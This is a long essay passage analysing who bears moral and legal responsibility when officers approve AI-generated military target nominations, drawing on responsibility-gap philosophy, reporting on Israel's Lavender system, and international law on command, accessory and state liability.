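The argument also has a moral version that does not depend on Article 57. The political theorists Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz set out its basis in *Crimes of Dispassion*, a 2023 article about autonomous weapons. They argue that some of the worst killing in history was systematic and unemotional. This is their reply to defenders of such weapons, who often say that machines without anger or fear would fight more humanely. They also argue that autonomous violence encourages people to treat their targets as worth less and weakens the moral agency of those who kill. They later made a similar argument about the speed and scale of AI target production.

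The damage to an approver would build up gradually. Someone approving a first strike may hesitate over the family next door. After 300 approvals with no visible consequence, the same estimate of civilian deaths is a familiar number. An Israeli officer whom Bo and Dorsey quote said that "because of the system, the targets never end" and that the team moved straight on to the next target even when somebody called off an attack.

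Another officer told +972 Magazine, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." He had lost people in the attacks of 7 October 2023 and said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier in mourning. His account fits Renic and Schwarz's fear that procedure makes killing easier, but it also suggests that an unemotional procedure might restrain revenge.

Nobody seems to have measured whether approvers accept more civilian deaths as their caseload grows. Some evidence from medicine suggests that using AI can erode skill. In a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, Polish doctors who had begun using AI in colonoscopies found precancerous growths in about 22 per cent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28 per cent before they started using AI. The study was observational, and it measured doctors' skill, which is different from an approver's restraint.

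Permissive orders may matter more than routine approval. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told Congress in September 2026 that if commanders decide to accept a certain level of civilian harm, the machine works within limits that humans have set. If those limits are too permissive, fast approval would increase the resulting harm.

### What an approver would need

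Feldstein was one of five witnesses at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* on 16 September. Another witness, the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." According to Military Times, she said that in many cases the person who makes the final decision lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation.

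Several practical conditions would address these complaints. Failing to meet one would be evidence that nobody had really judged the target. It would not automatically make the strike unlawful, because the legal test is whether the attacker took feasible precautions.

An approver needs access to the evidence behind a nomination, and ideally to evidence that the software did not produce. A bipartisan House bill would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Commanders would need more analysts, and some real targets would escape while staff looked for confirmation. The bill exempts missile defence, where a delay of seconds could be fatal. Elsewhere, the check would achieve little if the second source were an intercepted call that the software had already used.

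Approvers also need to be able to reject a nomination without harming their careers. An army that judges officers by the number of targets they produce discourages rejection. Commanders would reasonably object that an overcautious officer could block lawful strikes and leave dangerous fighters alive. One answer is to protect rejections made in good faith but let a superior overrule them and approve the target in their own name. Rejection rates would also be informative, because if one nomination in ten is wrong, an approver who has passed 200 in a row is probably not checking them. But a quota for rejections would encourage people to reject targets at random.

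A cap on the number of nominations would protect the time for review. If each review takes 30 minutes, ten reviewers working eight-hour shifts can handle 160 nominations a day, and the commander would have to choose which 160 matter most. The cap would hamper the military most in the first days of a large war, when there are many targets and some will soon move. If the cap depended on the number of trained reviewers, a commander could raise it by adding more of them, and imminent attacks could be exempt.

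A written reason for each approval would help investigators afterwards. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the commission that AI can speed up strikes so much that it becomes difficult to tell whether anyone exercised real discernment. Senator Adam Schiff's U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would require records of target data, decision logic and operators' actions, but that provision would not require approvers to explain their decisions. Spending two minutes writing a reason for each of a thousand nominations a day would take about 33 working hours, which a large headquarters could staff. The greater danger is that approvers would paste the same sentence every time, so auditors would have to compare a sample of the reasons with the folders.

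A minimum review time is the easiest condition to check but also the easiest to criticise, since no treaty sets a number of minutes. The Lantos hearing opened with a case in which seconds were enough. In Kirkuk in 2004, an American squad leader, Nick Ellison, met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. An approver studying a score might not learn as much in an hour as Ellison did from seeing a face.

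A minimum review time would be harder for some militaries and commanders to meet than for others. At 30 minutes each, a thousand nominations would take 500 hours to review at every stage of approval, or 63 people working an eight-hour shift. A large military could find more analysts and lawyers, but a commander who decided each strike personally could review only 16 nominations in a shift, and would have to delegate or strike less.

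Armed forces could instead use the minimum review time to decide who must approve a target. For example, an approval made in under ten minutes might have to go to a more senior officer unless the target was about to fire. The American casualty ceilings worked in much the same way, and no treaty contained those numbers either. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill is more selective. It would send uncertain or unusual outputs for further human review, which Just Security considers one of the bill's stronger provisions. This would save time on clear cases but miss errors in outputs to which the software assigned high confidence.

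Militaries could choose the number of minutes by experiment. Mysyshyn wants them to test systems under realistic time pressure, and Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that existing tests of AI models reveal little about how the models behave in hurried, hierarchical settings. Trainers could plant known errors in a list, give approvers one, ten or 30 minutes for each nomination, and record how many errors they catch. If approvers caught far more at ten minutes than at one, a commander who allowed only one minute for a target that could wait would struggle to argue that a longer check was not feasible.

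## The view that the approver cannot fairly be blamed

If a hurried approval involves no real judgement, as Bo and Dorsey fear, it is hard to say what the approver did wrong. West would answer that the approver was wrong to sign at all. Arguments by several philosophers suggest instead that blaming the approver may be unfair. Blame is fair only if a person had enough control over what happened and knew enough about it, and an approver working quickly through an opaque list may have too little of both. But most of these philosophers wrote about machines that act without approval, and their arguments are somewhat weaker when a person can still refuse.

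### Control and knowledge

The conditions of control and knowledge go back to Aristotle, who excused people who acted under force or in ignorance. A nurse who gives a patient too much of a drug is not to blame if someone jogged her arm or the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle, but she is to blame if the label was right and she didn't read it.

Both conditions come in degrees. The less time an approver has to review a target, the less she knows about it. At the extreme, Israeli officers spent 20 seconds on a target and checked little more than that he was a man. Opaque software also limits what an approver can know, and more time won't help her if nobody can explain why the software gave someone a score of 80. Ranking can also mislead her, because a name near the top of a list looks as though it has already passed a test.

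Speed reduces an approver's control less than her knowledge, since she can press "reject" as easily after a second as after an hour. But if she can't tell which names are wrong, she can only reject names at random or reject them all. She also has no say over the threshold, the data or the length of the list. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes a similar division of the idea of a responsibility gap, into gaps in knowledge and misalignments of control.

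### Machines that choose for themselves

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's 2004 article *The responsibility gap*. Matthias starts with ordinary machines, which come with a manual describing what they will do. An operator who switches one on accepts responsibility for the results as long as it works as described. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible.

A machine that keeps learning while in use fits neither rule. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that photographs the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross and uses the records to choose its route. It then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't steer it there, and the programmer chose a sound method but couldn't foresee what the vehicle would learn after landing. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to deserve blame. He doubts that society will give up such machines, so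 he thinks morality and the law will have to deal with this gap in responsibility.

Matthias discusses human approval only briefly, in a footnote to his example of a program that looks for lung cancer in images of cells. He calls it "the trivial solution" to have an expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, and he rejects this only because the program was meant for places without an expert. A military headquarters has experts, so that solution seems to be available there.

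However, Matthias also writes that people cannot supervise a machine that has more information than they do, or one that works too fast and with too many variables for them to control. An approver with 20 seconds may face both problems. But in targeting the attacker often chooses to hurry, whereas the software in Matthias's example runs 16 lifts in a tower and has to respond while passengers wait.

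The best-known military version of the argument is Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender, and asks who could be guilty of the crime. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the aircraft might choose the wrong targets, and they can't predict what a learning machine will do. Unlike a gunner whose shell lands off target, the commander is using a weapon that picks its own targets, and the more it does so, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its choices. Punishing the aircraft would make no sense, because it can't suffer.

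Sparrow believes that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for each death, and that killing people without this treats them like vermin. He therefore thinks it would be wrong to use such weapons, because it would be unfair either to the victims, whose deaths nobody would answer for, or to an officer who took the blame for something she didn't control.

Sparrow thought that requiring a human to approve each use of force would avoid the dilemma "in the short-to-medium term", until military competition led to the human's removal. But he noted that part of the problem remains even while people make the final decision. For example, a fighter pilot may rely on software that turns radar data into icons marking other aircraft as friends or enemies. Sparrow asked whether the pilot is still responsible if an icon is wrong, and left the question open.

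An approver can't use the excuse that Sparrow offers the commander, that the machine made the choice after it had left her control, because no attack happens without the approver's assent. She can plead only that she believed what was on the screen and didn't know it was wrong. That excuse would be much the same if a human spotter had misidentified the target, and whether it succeeds depends on what she could have found out. So when a human must approve each attack, a responsibility gap no longer follows from the weapon's design alone. Whether there is one depends on the approver's training, evidence and time.

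### Which gaps speed opens

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias and Sparrow described only one of four gaps. They add that software can contribute to these gaps even if it doesn't learn. This matters for targeting, because militaries rarely disclose whether their systems keep learning in use.

Matthias and Sparrow described the culpability gap, in which nobody deserves the blame. Speed excuses an approver only if she couldn't reasonably have slowed down, or had no way of knowing that she needed to. Even then, there is no gap if somebody else deserves the blame.

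Moral accountability means being able to explain one's reasons to other people. A doctor who uses diagnostic software may be unable to tell a patient how it reached its result. Speed makes explaining much harder. If an officer approved a strike after 20 seconds and the dead man's brother asked her why, she could say little more than that the system had listed him. Her answer would be just as poor if the man really had been a fighter, so moral accountability can be missing even when nobody has made a mistake.

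Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain themselves to a body, such as a court or parliament, that can question them and impose consequences. Speed probably weakens it less than the way software shifts decisions to other people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how discretion passes from officials who handle individual cases to programmers and data analysts, often in private companies, whose work outsiders seldom see. In targeting, the choice of a threshold could pass to them in the same way. Speed adds to the problem by leaving thin records. A committee could question an officer about one approval, but she might remember nothing useful about 200.

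Active responsibility is the duty to prevent future harm. A gap opens when people don't recognise this duty, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know they must use a new AI weapon lawfully but fail to because they have too little training or can't resist pressure from their superiors. Speed affects this gap most directly, because an approver who would normally check whether a family lives in a house no longer has time to do so. The gap exists before anyone dies, so a military can still close it with better training or more reviewers.

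### When blame lands on the wrong person

After an accident, people often blame someone who had little control over what happened. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the system.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An indicator light had gone out, so operators thought a valve had closed. The light showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent, and the valve was stuck open. Many people blamed the operators for misreading the situation, though the designers had given them a misleading display. An approver who sees a score and a photograph, but not the age of the data, could make a similar mistake.

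The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona is a less clear-cut case. A self-driving test car killed a pedestrian while a human operator sat behind the wheel. Prosecutors charged the operator, who had been looking at her phone, but not the company. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think it too simple to treat her as the only person in control. Uber had chosen to test technology that was not yet safe on public roads, and Arizona had let it do so to attract technology companies. The operator had done something wrong, but others had made a crash more likely and largely escaped blame.

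Elish's idea can apply even if there is no responsibility gap. Several people may deserve blame for a mistaken strike, but the approver's name is on the log and the engineer's may not be. Investigators who stopped at the log would find someone to punish without learning who set the threshold or the length of the shift. The approver isn't necessarily innocent, since she may deserve a small share of the blame even if she receives all of it.

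### What people in the loop feel responsible for

A system may also affect how responsible the person overseeing it feels. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't blame me* with a simulated delivery drone. They recruited 280 people online and analysed results from 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone got into trouble, for example in bad weather. After each video, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all.

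A simulated AI system greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe. One group could choose from all six actions, and the other groups from four, two or one. The correct action was always available until the last flight, when every action led to a crash. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that they were responsible for the crash.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than those in each of the groups with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. People with one action also felt that they had known less and had done less to cause the crash. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups, so there is no sign that people who felt less responsible blamed the developer more. The abstract reports no change in ratings of the AI either, but the results section reports a significant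 difference between the groups with one and six actions.

A screen that offers one name and an "approve" button resembles the condition with one action, where people could also refuse but did so in only about 3 per cent of decisions. However, rejecting a nomination stops the attack, whereas rejecting every action couldn't save the drone. The approver therefore has a real choice if she knows enough to make it.

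All participants had seven seconds, so the experiment can't show whether shorter reviews make people feel less responsible. The participants were also not trained overseers, and nobody could get hurt. A person who feels blameless may still be to blame. The practical danger is that approvers who come to feel less responsible will look less hard for mistakes, which would widen the gap in active responsibility.

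### Replies from earlier choices, tolerable risk and command

A drunk driver may have too little control to avoid hitting a cyclist, but he is still to blame, because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving home. Philosophers call this tracing blame to an earlier choice. (This is different from the tracing condition for human control that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed.) Similarly, an officer who volunteered to approve targets, knew she would get 200 names a shift and raised no objection has a weak excuse when she runs out of time.

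This reply can close a culpability gap only if the earlier choice was free and its risks were foreseeable. The philosopher Manuel Vargas has argued that people often can't foresee what such a choice will lead to. A conscript may never have chosen the post. An analyst who took the job when it involved five names a day may have seen the number rise gradually, with no clear point at which to object.

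Some philosophers have suggested that people could accept responsibility in advance without being at fault. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens argue that a person of sufficiently high standing could take "blank check" responsibility for autonomous military robots. Nyholm and Lang similarly propose that those involved with opaque medical AI voluntarily take on some responsibility for harms they weren't strictly to blame for. Such promises could narrow both accountability gaps by giving victims and the public someone to question, but they can't make an innocent person culpable. A lieutenant who signs because her superior tells her to hasn't volunteered for this responsibility, and she lacks the standing to take it on.

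Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that nobody will be to blame for some deaths but deny that this is always a moral problem. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and weather. If a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years destroys it, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because a stronger bridge would have been a poor use of money. Regulators have to judge a drug's rate of side effects across all patients. If they have accepted one case of hallucinations in 1,000 patients, a single case doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. Simpson and Müller hold that the company selling the drug is responsible for the harm but not necessarily to blame for it.

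Applied to target lists, this reply implies that some culpability gaps are acceptable, provided that the military has kept the risk as low as feasible and shared it fairly. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that Simpson and Müller leave open what counts as reasonable care with AI, and that experts might set the limit to suit themselves. This worry is more serious in war, because the civilians who bear the risk have no say in it and usually gain nothing from it. Hurry also undermines the comparison. If a military tested its software with reviewers who took ten minutes, the test doesn't show how reliable it is with reviewers who take 20 seconds. Using it with the faster reviewers is, in Simpson and Müller's terms, like driving a seven-ton truck over a bridge built for five.

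Simpson and Müller also reject Sparrow's comparison of autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make choices but can't fully answer for them. They say the adults who arm the children are plainly responsible. Someone who lets a learner drive alone can't escape blame by pointing out that the learner was almost competent.

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders can have enough control over an autonomous weapon to be responsible for what it does, even though they don't choose each target. Roughly, they have this control if the harm depends on their order across a suitable range of circumstances. By this standard, an approver has control even with 20 seconds, because the strike depends on her assent. The argument can therefore help close a culpability gap by removing the excuse that nobody had control. It does not show that the commander or the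 approver knew enough, and it gives neither of them reasons to offer the victim's family.

### Many hands

Another reply is that AI has little to do with the problem. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", the difficulty of saying who is responsible when many officials contribute to a decision. In targeting, an analyst may use an old photograph, an engineer may lower a threshold and a lawyer may accept the classification before an officer approves the target. Each mistake might be harmless without the others.

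If 50 human analysts produced the same 200 names and the officer had the same time to review them, she would be in much the same position, which suggests that numbers and division of labour explain most of it. But she could call an analyst to ask why a name was there, and the analysts would probably make different mistakes from one another. Software may repeat one mistake across the whole list, and perhaps nobody can explain it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore treat AI as adding to an older problem.

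This reply closes much of the culpability gap and the gap in public accountability, but not all of either. Thompson didn't think that officials should escape blame just because many of them were involved. He wanted to judge each official by what they had contributed and whether they had acted in ignorance or under compulsion. None of these replies does much for active responsibility beyond warning people that they will have to answer for what they do.

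### One wrong name in 200

Suppose an officer approves 200 names in an eight-hour shift, an average of two minutes and 24 seconds each. One name belongs to a teacher who bought a second-hand phone from a fighter. His folder contains a record of the sale, but she would need ten minutes to find it. She approves his name and the strike kills him, although it could have waited a day without any loss.

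Tests have shown that one name in 200 is wrong, so the software is right about any single name 99.5 per cent of the time. But if the errors are independent, a list of 200 names has about a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one error.

| | She could have slowed down | She could not have slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| She knew the error rate | She is clearly to blame, because she knew the danger and could have reduced it | She is less to blame, depending on what a refusal would have cost her |
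| She did not know it | She is to blame if she should have asked | She has the strongest excuse, unless she freely accepted the job knowing what it involved |

Matthias might say that the error rate settles nothing, since he writes in a footnote that a statistical fact about how often machines work well doesn't guarantee against errors or settle who is responsible. The officer indeed couldn't tell from the rate which name was wrong. But a pharmacist who knows that one bottle in 200 has the wrong label, and has time to check them, is to blame if she hands them all out unchecked, even though she doesn't know which bottle it is.

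If the officer had slowed down to ten minutes per name, she could have checked only 48 in her shift, leaving 152 for someone else or for another day. If her commander would have accepted that, she has little excuse. She also can't appeal to Simpson and Müller's notion of tolerable risk, because a feasible check would have found the sale of the phone.

Even if her commander wouldn't have accepted it, she could still have refused to sign, or passed the names up as unchecked. If the worst consequence was an unpleasant conversation, she should have done one or the other. If she faced prison for disobedience, most people would blame her much less, though perhaps not excuse her entirely, since the teacher faced death. Her excuse is strongest if the military had also told her that analysts had already checked every folder, and she had no reason to doubt it. Even then, the teacher's death would leave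 a culpability gap only if the people who told her this and those who set the number at 200 also had a good excuse.

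## The view that responsibility moves to those who set the pace

When an officer approves 200 names in a shift, other people have set that number. They also decided whether to use the software, what score a name needed to be listed, how many civilians a strike was allowed to kill and how many reviewers to employ. Several lawyers think people should be held responsible chiefly for these earlier choices, which largely determine how many names are wrong and whether anyone has time to catch the errors.

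Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024) divides responsibility among the engineers who choose the training data and safeguards, the commanders who decide how to use the finished system, and the operators who must verify targets. It argues that AI does not create a responsibility gap, because people who had control over a system but did not exercise it cannot claim they had none, and giving up control may itself break the law.

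Military doctrine gives this view some support. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes mission command, which NATO and many Western forces have adopted. Leaders state their aim, set the level of acceptable risk and trust subordinates to work out how to proceed. Under Australian doctrine, commanders have responsibility and accountability. A commander who decides how many errors to tolerate in a target list has set a level of acceptable risk.

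### The reported settings of Lavender

Most of what outsiders know about such choices comes from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers interviewed for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). In earlier wars, they said, the military bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer first had to cross-check the incriminating evidence, find the man's address and establish when he was there. After 7 October 2023 the military decided that it could bomb any member of Hamas's military wing at home. Analysts could build files by hand for a few dozen people but not for tens of thousands, so the military turned to software.

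About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found about 90 per cent were right. Commanders then gave officers blanket permission to adopt the list without examining the evidence behind each name. A senior officer called B. said a strike still depended on a check of expected civilian harm.

The IDF disputed much of this in a written reply to the Guardian, which published its own report on the officers' accounts.

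| Choice | What officers told +972 Magazine | What the IDF replied |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to attack | Every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank | Members of organised armed groups are lawful targets, and its legal policy did not change during the war |
| Score needed | Lower on days when targets ran short | It uses no AI system that identifies fighters or predicts who is one |
| Check on each name | Confirm that the target is a man | Analysts must independently verify every target |
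| Permitted civilian deaths | 15 or 20 for a junior fighter, and several times more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander | Procedures require an individual assessment for each target, not one by category |
| Place of attack | Usually the family home | It rejects any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes |
| Weapon | Unguided bombs for junior fighters, to save expensive ones | Most munitions were precision-guided, and trained pilots can drop unguided ones accurately |

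Some of these statements are compatible, since a military can regard every fighter as a lawful target throughout a war and still change its mind about bombing junior ones in their homes. Elliott notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes a November 2023 acknowledgement that the IDF used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

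The two sides contradict each other about the checks and the permitted deaths. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes from the available evidence that the tools did more for speed than for accuracy, but cautions that nobody can fully test the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders.

### What an approver could not see

If the officers' account is right, the hand check was a weak basis for blanket permission. The sample of 300 names was probably large enough, since chance alone would usually shift the result by no more than three or four percentage points. But the result applied only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. B. said that officers attacked at a lower threshold when targets ran short, while superiors shouted "Bring us more targets". At times, he said, a broader definition of a Hamas operative included police officers and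 civil defence workers. The share of mistakes would almost certainly have been higher at those times.

The meaning of the 90 per cent figure is also unclear. +972 Magazine describes it in one place as accuracy in identifying a person's affiliation with Hamas, and in another as accuracy in identifying membership of its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a clerk could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. A source who had worked with the data science team said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

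Someone also had to keep the data current. Palestinians often changed phones during the war or passed them to relatives, so a man could be given a fighter's score because he had the fighter's old phone. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. An approver who checked only whether a voice was male would have missed nearly all of these errors.

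The error rate and the permitted civilian deaths also compound each other. If ten strikes on alleged junior fighters each kill the target and 15 civilians around him, and one of the ten men is not a fighter, the strikes kill nine fighters and 151 civilians, or almost 17 civilians for each fighter. Each strike stays within a limit of 15 civilians around the target, but the overall ratio exceeds 15 to one. This is a worst case, because many strikes would kill fewer people than the limit allowed. Whoever accepted both the error rate and the limit had reason to calculate this ratio, but an approver looking at one name did not.

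A fixed number of tolerable civilian deaths is legally doubtful even if the software makes no mistakes. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) cites Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, who said that 15 civilian deaths might sometimes be proportionate, but that nobody could set a tolerable number for a whole category of targets and assume that each strike would be lawful. Her objection would be much weaker if the number was only a ceiling and commanders assessed each strike below it.

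### Whether the policy or the software did the harm

The same testimony supports a different explanation, that Israeli policy caused the harm and AI had little to do with it. The military decided to attack fighters of every rank before it decided to automate. People chose how many civilian deaths to permit, preferred to strike homes and saved the guided bombs for more important targets. A military using paper files under the same rules would also have killed many civilians.

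The killing of Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, in late 2023 fits this explanation well. According to Scharf and Bazzy, an experimental AI tool analysed his intercepted calls and estimated where he was. Commanders approved the strike despite internal warnings that it would require destroying several apartment buildings, and it killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. Scharf and Bazzy present the case as an example of how AI complicates accountability, but the tool supplied only a rough location, and the commanders knew about the buildings when they approved the strike.

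Nobody has shown publicly how many of the deaths in Gaza would not have happened without the software. Scharf and Bazzy attribute roughly 25,000 deaths to strikes on targets that AI systems identified. Their footnote gives the number of targets struck in the first 27 days but does not explain how anyone separated these deaths from the rest.

Even so, the policy would have been much harder to carry out by hand. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior fighters before the war, so the military did not know who they were. An order to attack all of them would have achieved little until the military could identify them. The commander of Unit 8200, the Israeli intelligence unit that developed Lavender, had written in a 2021 book that people were a "bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

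The policy explanation therefore gives more reason to blame the people who made the choices, but less reason to think that rules about AI would have prevented the harm. If the list had been produced more slowly, with the same number of deaths permitted per strike, fewer people would have died, but each strike would have been just as hard to justify.

### When the commander's subordinate is innocent

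Command responsibility seems the obvious way to prosecute someone who set the pace. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to prevent breaches by the people under them and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. Under Article 86, superiors can be held responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or had information that should have revealed it, and failed to take all feasible measures to stop or punish it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies to military commanders who knew or "should have known" that their forces were committing or about to commit crimes.

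Article 28 is closer to a negligence standard than most of the Rome Statute, but it applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If an approver honestly believed that a teacher on her list was a fighter, she probably committed no war crime, in which case her commander can't be guilty of failing to prevent one. A commander who gives approvers too little time and information to notice such mistakes therefore strengthens both their defence and his own.

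Scharf and Bazzy propose that judges treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders would have to test and monitor the software much as they train and supervise soldiers, and prosecutors would look for the people at fault when the software went wrong. Scharf and Bazzy would also extend the idea of a commander to developers and procurement officers who shape what the system does.

The comparison is useful as a description of good supervision, but command responsibility requires a crime that the commander failed to prevent. Software cannot commit one because, as Scharf and Bazzy accept, it has no intention or knowledge. A developer also lacks the effective control over forces that Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires. Scharf and Bazzy think judges could adapt the doctrine without a new treaty, but the Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and defence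 lawyers would invoke that rule.

Article 25(3)(a) of the statute better fits cases where the approver is innocent. It says a person can commit a crime through someone else, whether or not that other person is criminally responsible. A commander who deliberately used unwitting officers to kill civilians could be guilty even if the officers were not. But prosecutors would have to prove the commander's own intent and knowledge, which is much harder than proving that he should have known.

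### Accessories to a crime

People who did not command anybody might still be liable for helping. Under Article 25(3)(d), someone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose can be guilty as an accessory. In 2014 the International Criminal Court convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, on this basis for supplying weapons and helping to organise an attack on the village of Bogoro. The judges found that he knew what the attackers intended.

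Scharf and Bazzy call an AI targeting system a "digital co-perpetrator" and compare its part in targeting to Katanga's part in the attack. He did not fire the shots, but the attackers relied on what he provided. Scharf and Bazzy would hold programmers, procurement officers and commanders liable as accessories if they knowingly contributed to a system that made unlawful attacks more likely. In the case of Lavender, these people could be prosecuted as well as the analysts who approved its names.

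But Katanga helped a group that meant to attack civilians. An army that means to kill fighters but is careless about it does not obviously have a criminal purpose. Article 25(3)(d) requires that the accused either aim to further the group's criminal activity or purpose, or know that the group intends to commit the crime. Scharf and Bazzy would sometimes require only that a person should have known of the danger, which is a considerably lower standard. They also argue that accessory liability would remove the incentive to stay ignorant of how a system works. But it could encourage ignorance if courts required actual knowledge, because an engineer who never measured the error rate would have a better defence than one who did.

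Two other scholars, Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake, argue for strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, whether intent, knowledge or carelessness. They rely on a doctrine from the Yugoslavia tribunal's *Tadić* judgment of 1999, under which members of a criminal group can be guilty of foreseeable crimes by other members. Scharf and Bazzy reply that this doctrine still requires a form of fault, since the accused must have been able to foresee the crime. They add that the International Criminal Court has never applied it and that the tribunal for Cambodia rejected it. Strict liability would need a new treaty, and some experts fear that governments would use the negotiations to weaken existing law.

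### The duty to build a working system

In 2000, the committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia expected commanders to have an effective system for evaluating targets. Such a system must exist before any particular strike, so an investigator can examine the threshold, the data and the number of reviewers without first proving that a lieutenant committed a crime.

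The committee also gave commanders a defence by writing that a small number of failures did not necessarily make precautions inadequate if they worked in a very high percentage of cases. A commander could cite a 90 per cent success rate, but ten wrong names in every hundred is a poor record for a system used to choose whom to kill, especially when an officer with more time could have found many of the errors.

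The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows how hard the duty is to enforce. American officials meant to hit a Yugoslav supply agency but got its address wrong. The committee cleared the aircrew because others had given them the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to try to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given them wrong information, and it recommended no further investigation of the bombing. Its report was advice to a prosecutor, and the duty it described carried no penalty of its own.

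### Making the state pay

A claim against the state does not require identifying a guilty individual. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do and, if the case demands it, liable to pay compensation for violations. Verfassungsblog points to customary rules that have the same effect and also bind Israel. A claimant can rely on both the engineer's error rate and the approver's 20-second review, because both people acted for the state.

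The claimant must still show that the state broke the law, and a reasonable mistake may not be a violation, even if it kills many people. The claimant also needs a court that can hear the case. In *Germany v. Italy* (2012), the International Court of Justice held that a state's immunity generally protects it from being sued in another country's courts over what its forces did in war. The International Court of Justice itself can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction.

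In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking fighter, killing all 290 people on board. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, but the two governments settled in 1996 before the judges ruled. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability, and no court decided whether anyone had acted unlawfully.

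Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposes a duty to pay compensation even where nobody was at fault. She first proposed "war torts" in 2016, for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons, and in 2022 she extended the idea to all civilian harm in war, whether lawful or not. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation. She bases the idea on domestic law for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, which makes a company pay for the damage even if it took every care. Under her proposal, families would not have to prove who lowered a threshold or why.

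War torts could also affect how fast a military works, depending on how much the state owes for each death. Suppose extra reviewers would cost $1 million and prevent 20 civilian deaths. If the state owed $100,000 per death, hiring them would save it $1 million overall. If it owed $5,000, which is more than American forces often paid as condolence money in Iraq, the deaths would cost it only $100,000 and the reviewers would look like a waste of money. With payments that low, a military could come to treat civilian deaths as an ordinary expense. No treaty has adopted Crootof's proposal, and states that frequently fight wars have good reason to resist it. Compensation also leaves the commander who set the pace unpunished, so it would work best alongside discipline or prosecution.

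### Suing or prosecuting the supplier

A company that builds targeting software may know more about the software's errors than the soldiers who use it. Families of people who died on the Iranian airliner sued the makers of the *Vincennes*'s Aegis combat system as well as the United States government. An American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because a statute barred claims over combat activities in wartime, and the judges held that families could not avoid the bar by suing the manufacturers.

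Even outside combat, American military contractors have a strong defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A supplier could probably rely on this defence if it disclosed its system's error rate and the military then approved the design. It would lose the defence if it hid the rate, though the bar on combat claims might still protect it. Responsibility for data is also likely to be disputed, as it already has been in Maven.

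The Rome Statute covers people but not companies. An executive can still be an accomplice. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq a chemical that it turned into mustard gas. He knew what Iraq would do with it. Target-ranking software has lawful uses, so prosecutors would struggle to prove that someone who sold it had the same knowledge. In the case of Lavender, the military built the system itself.

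### Who wrote the decision down

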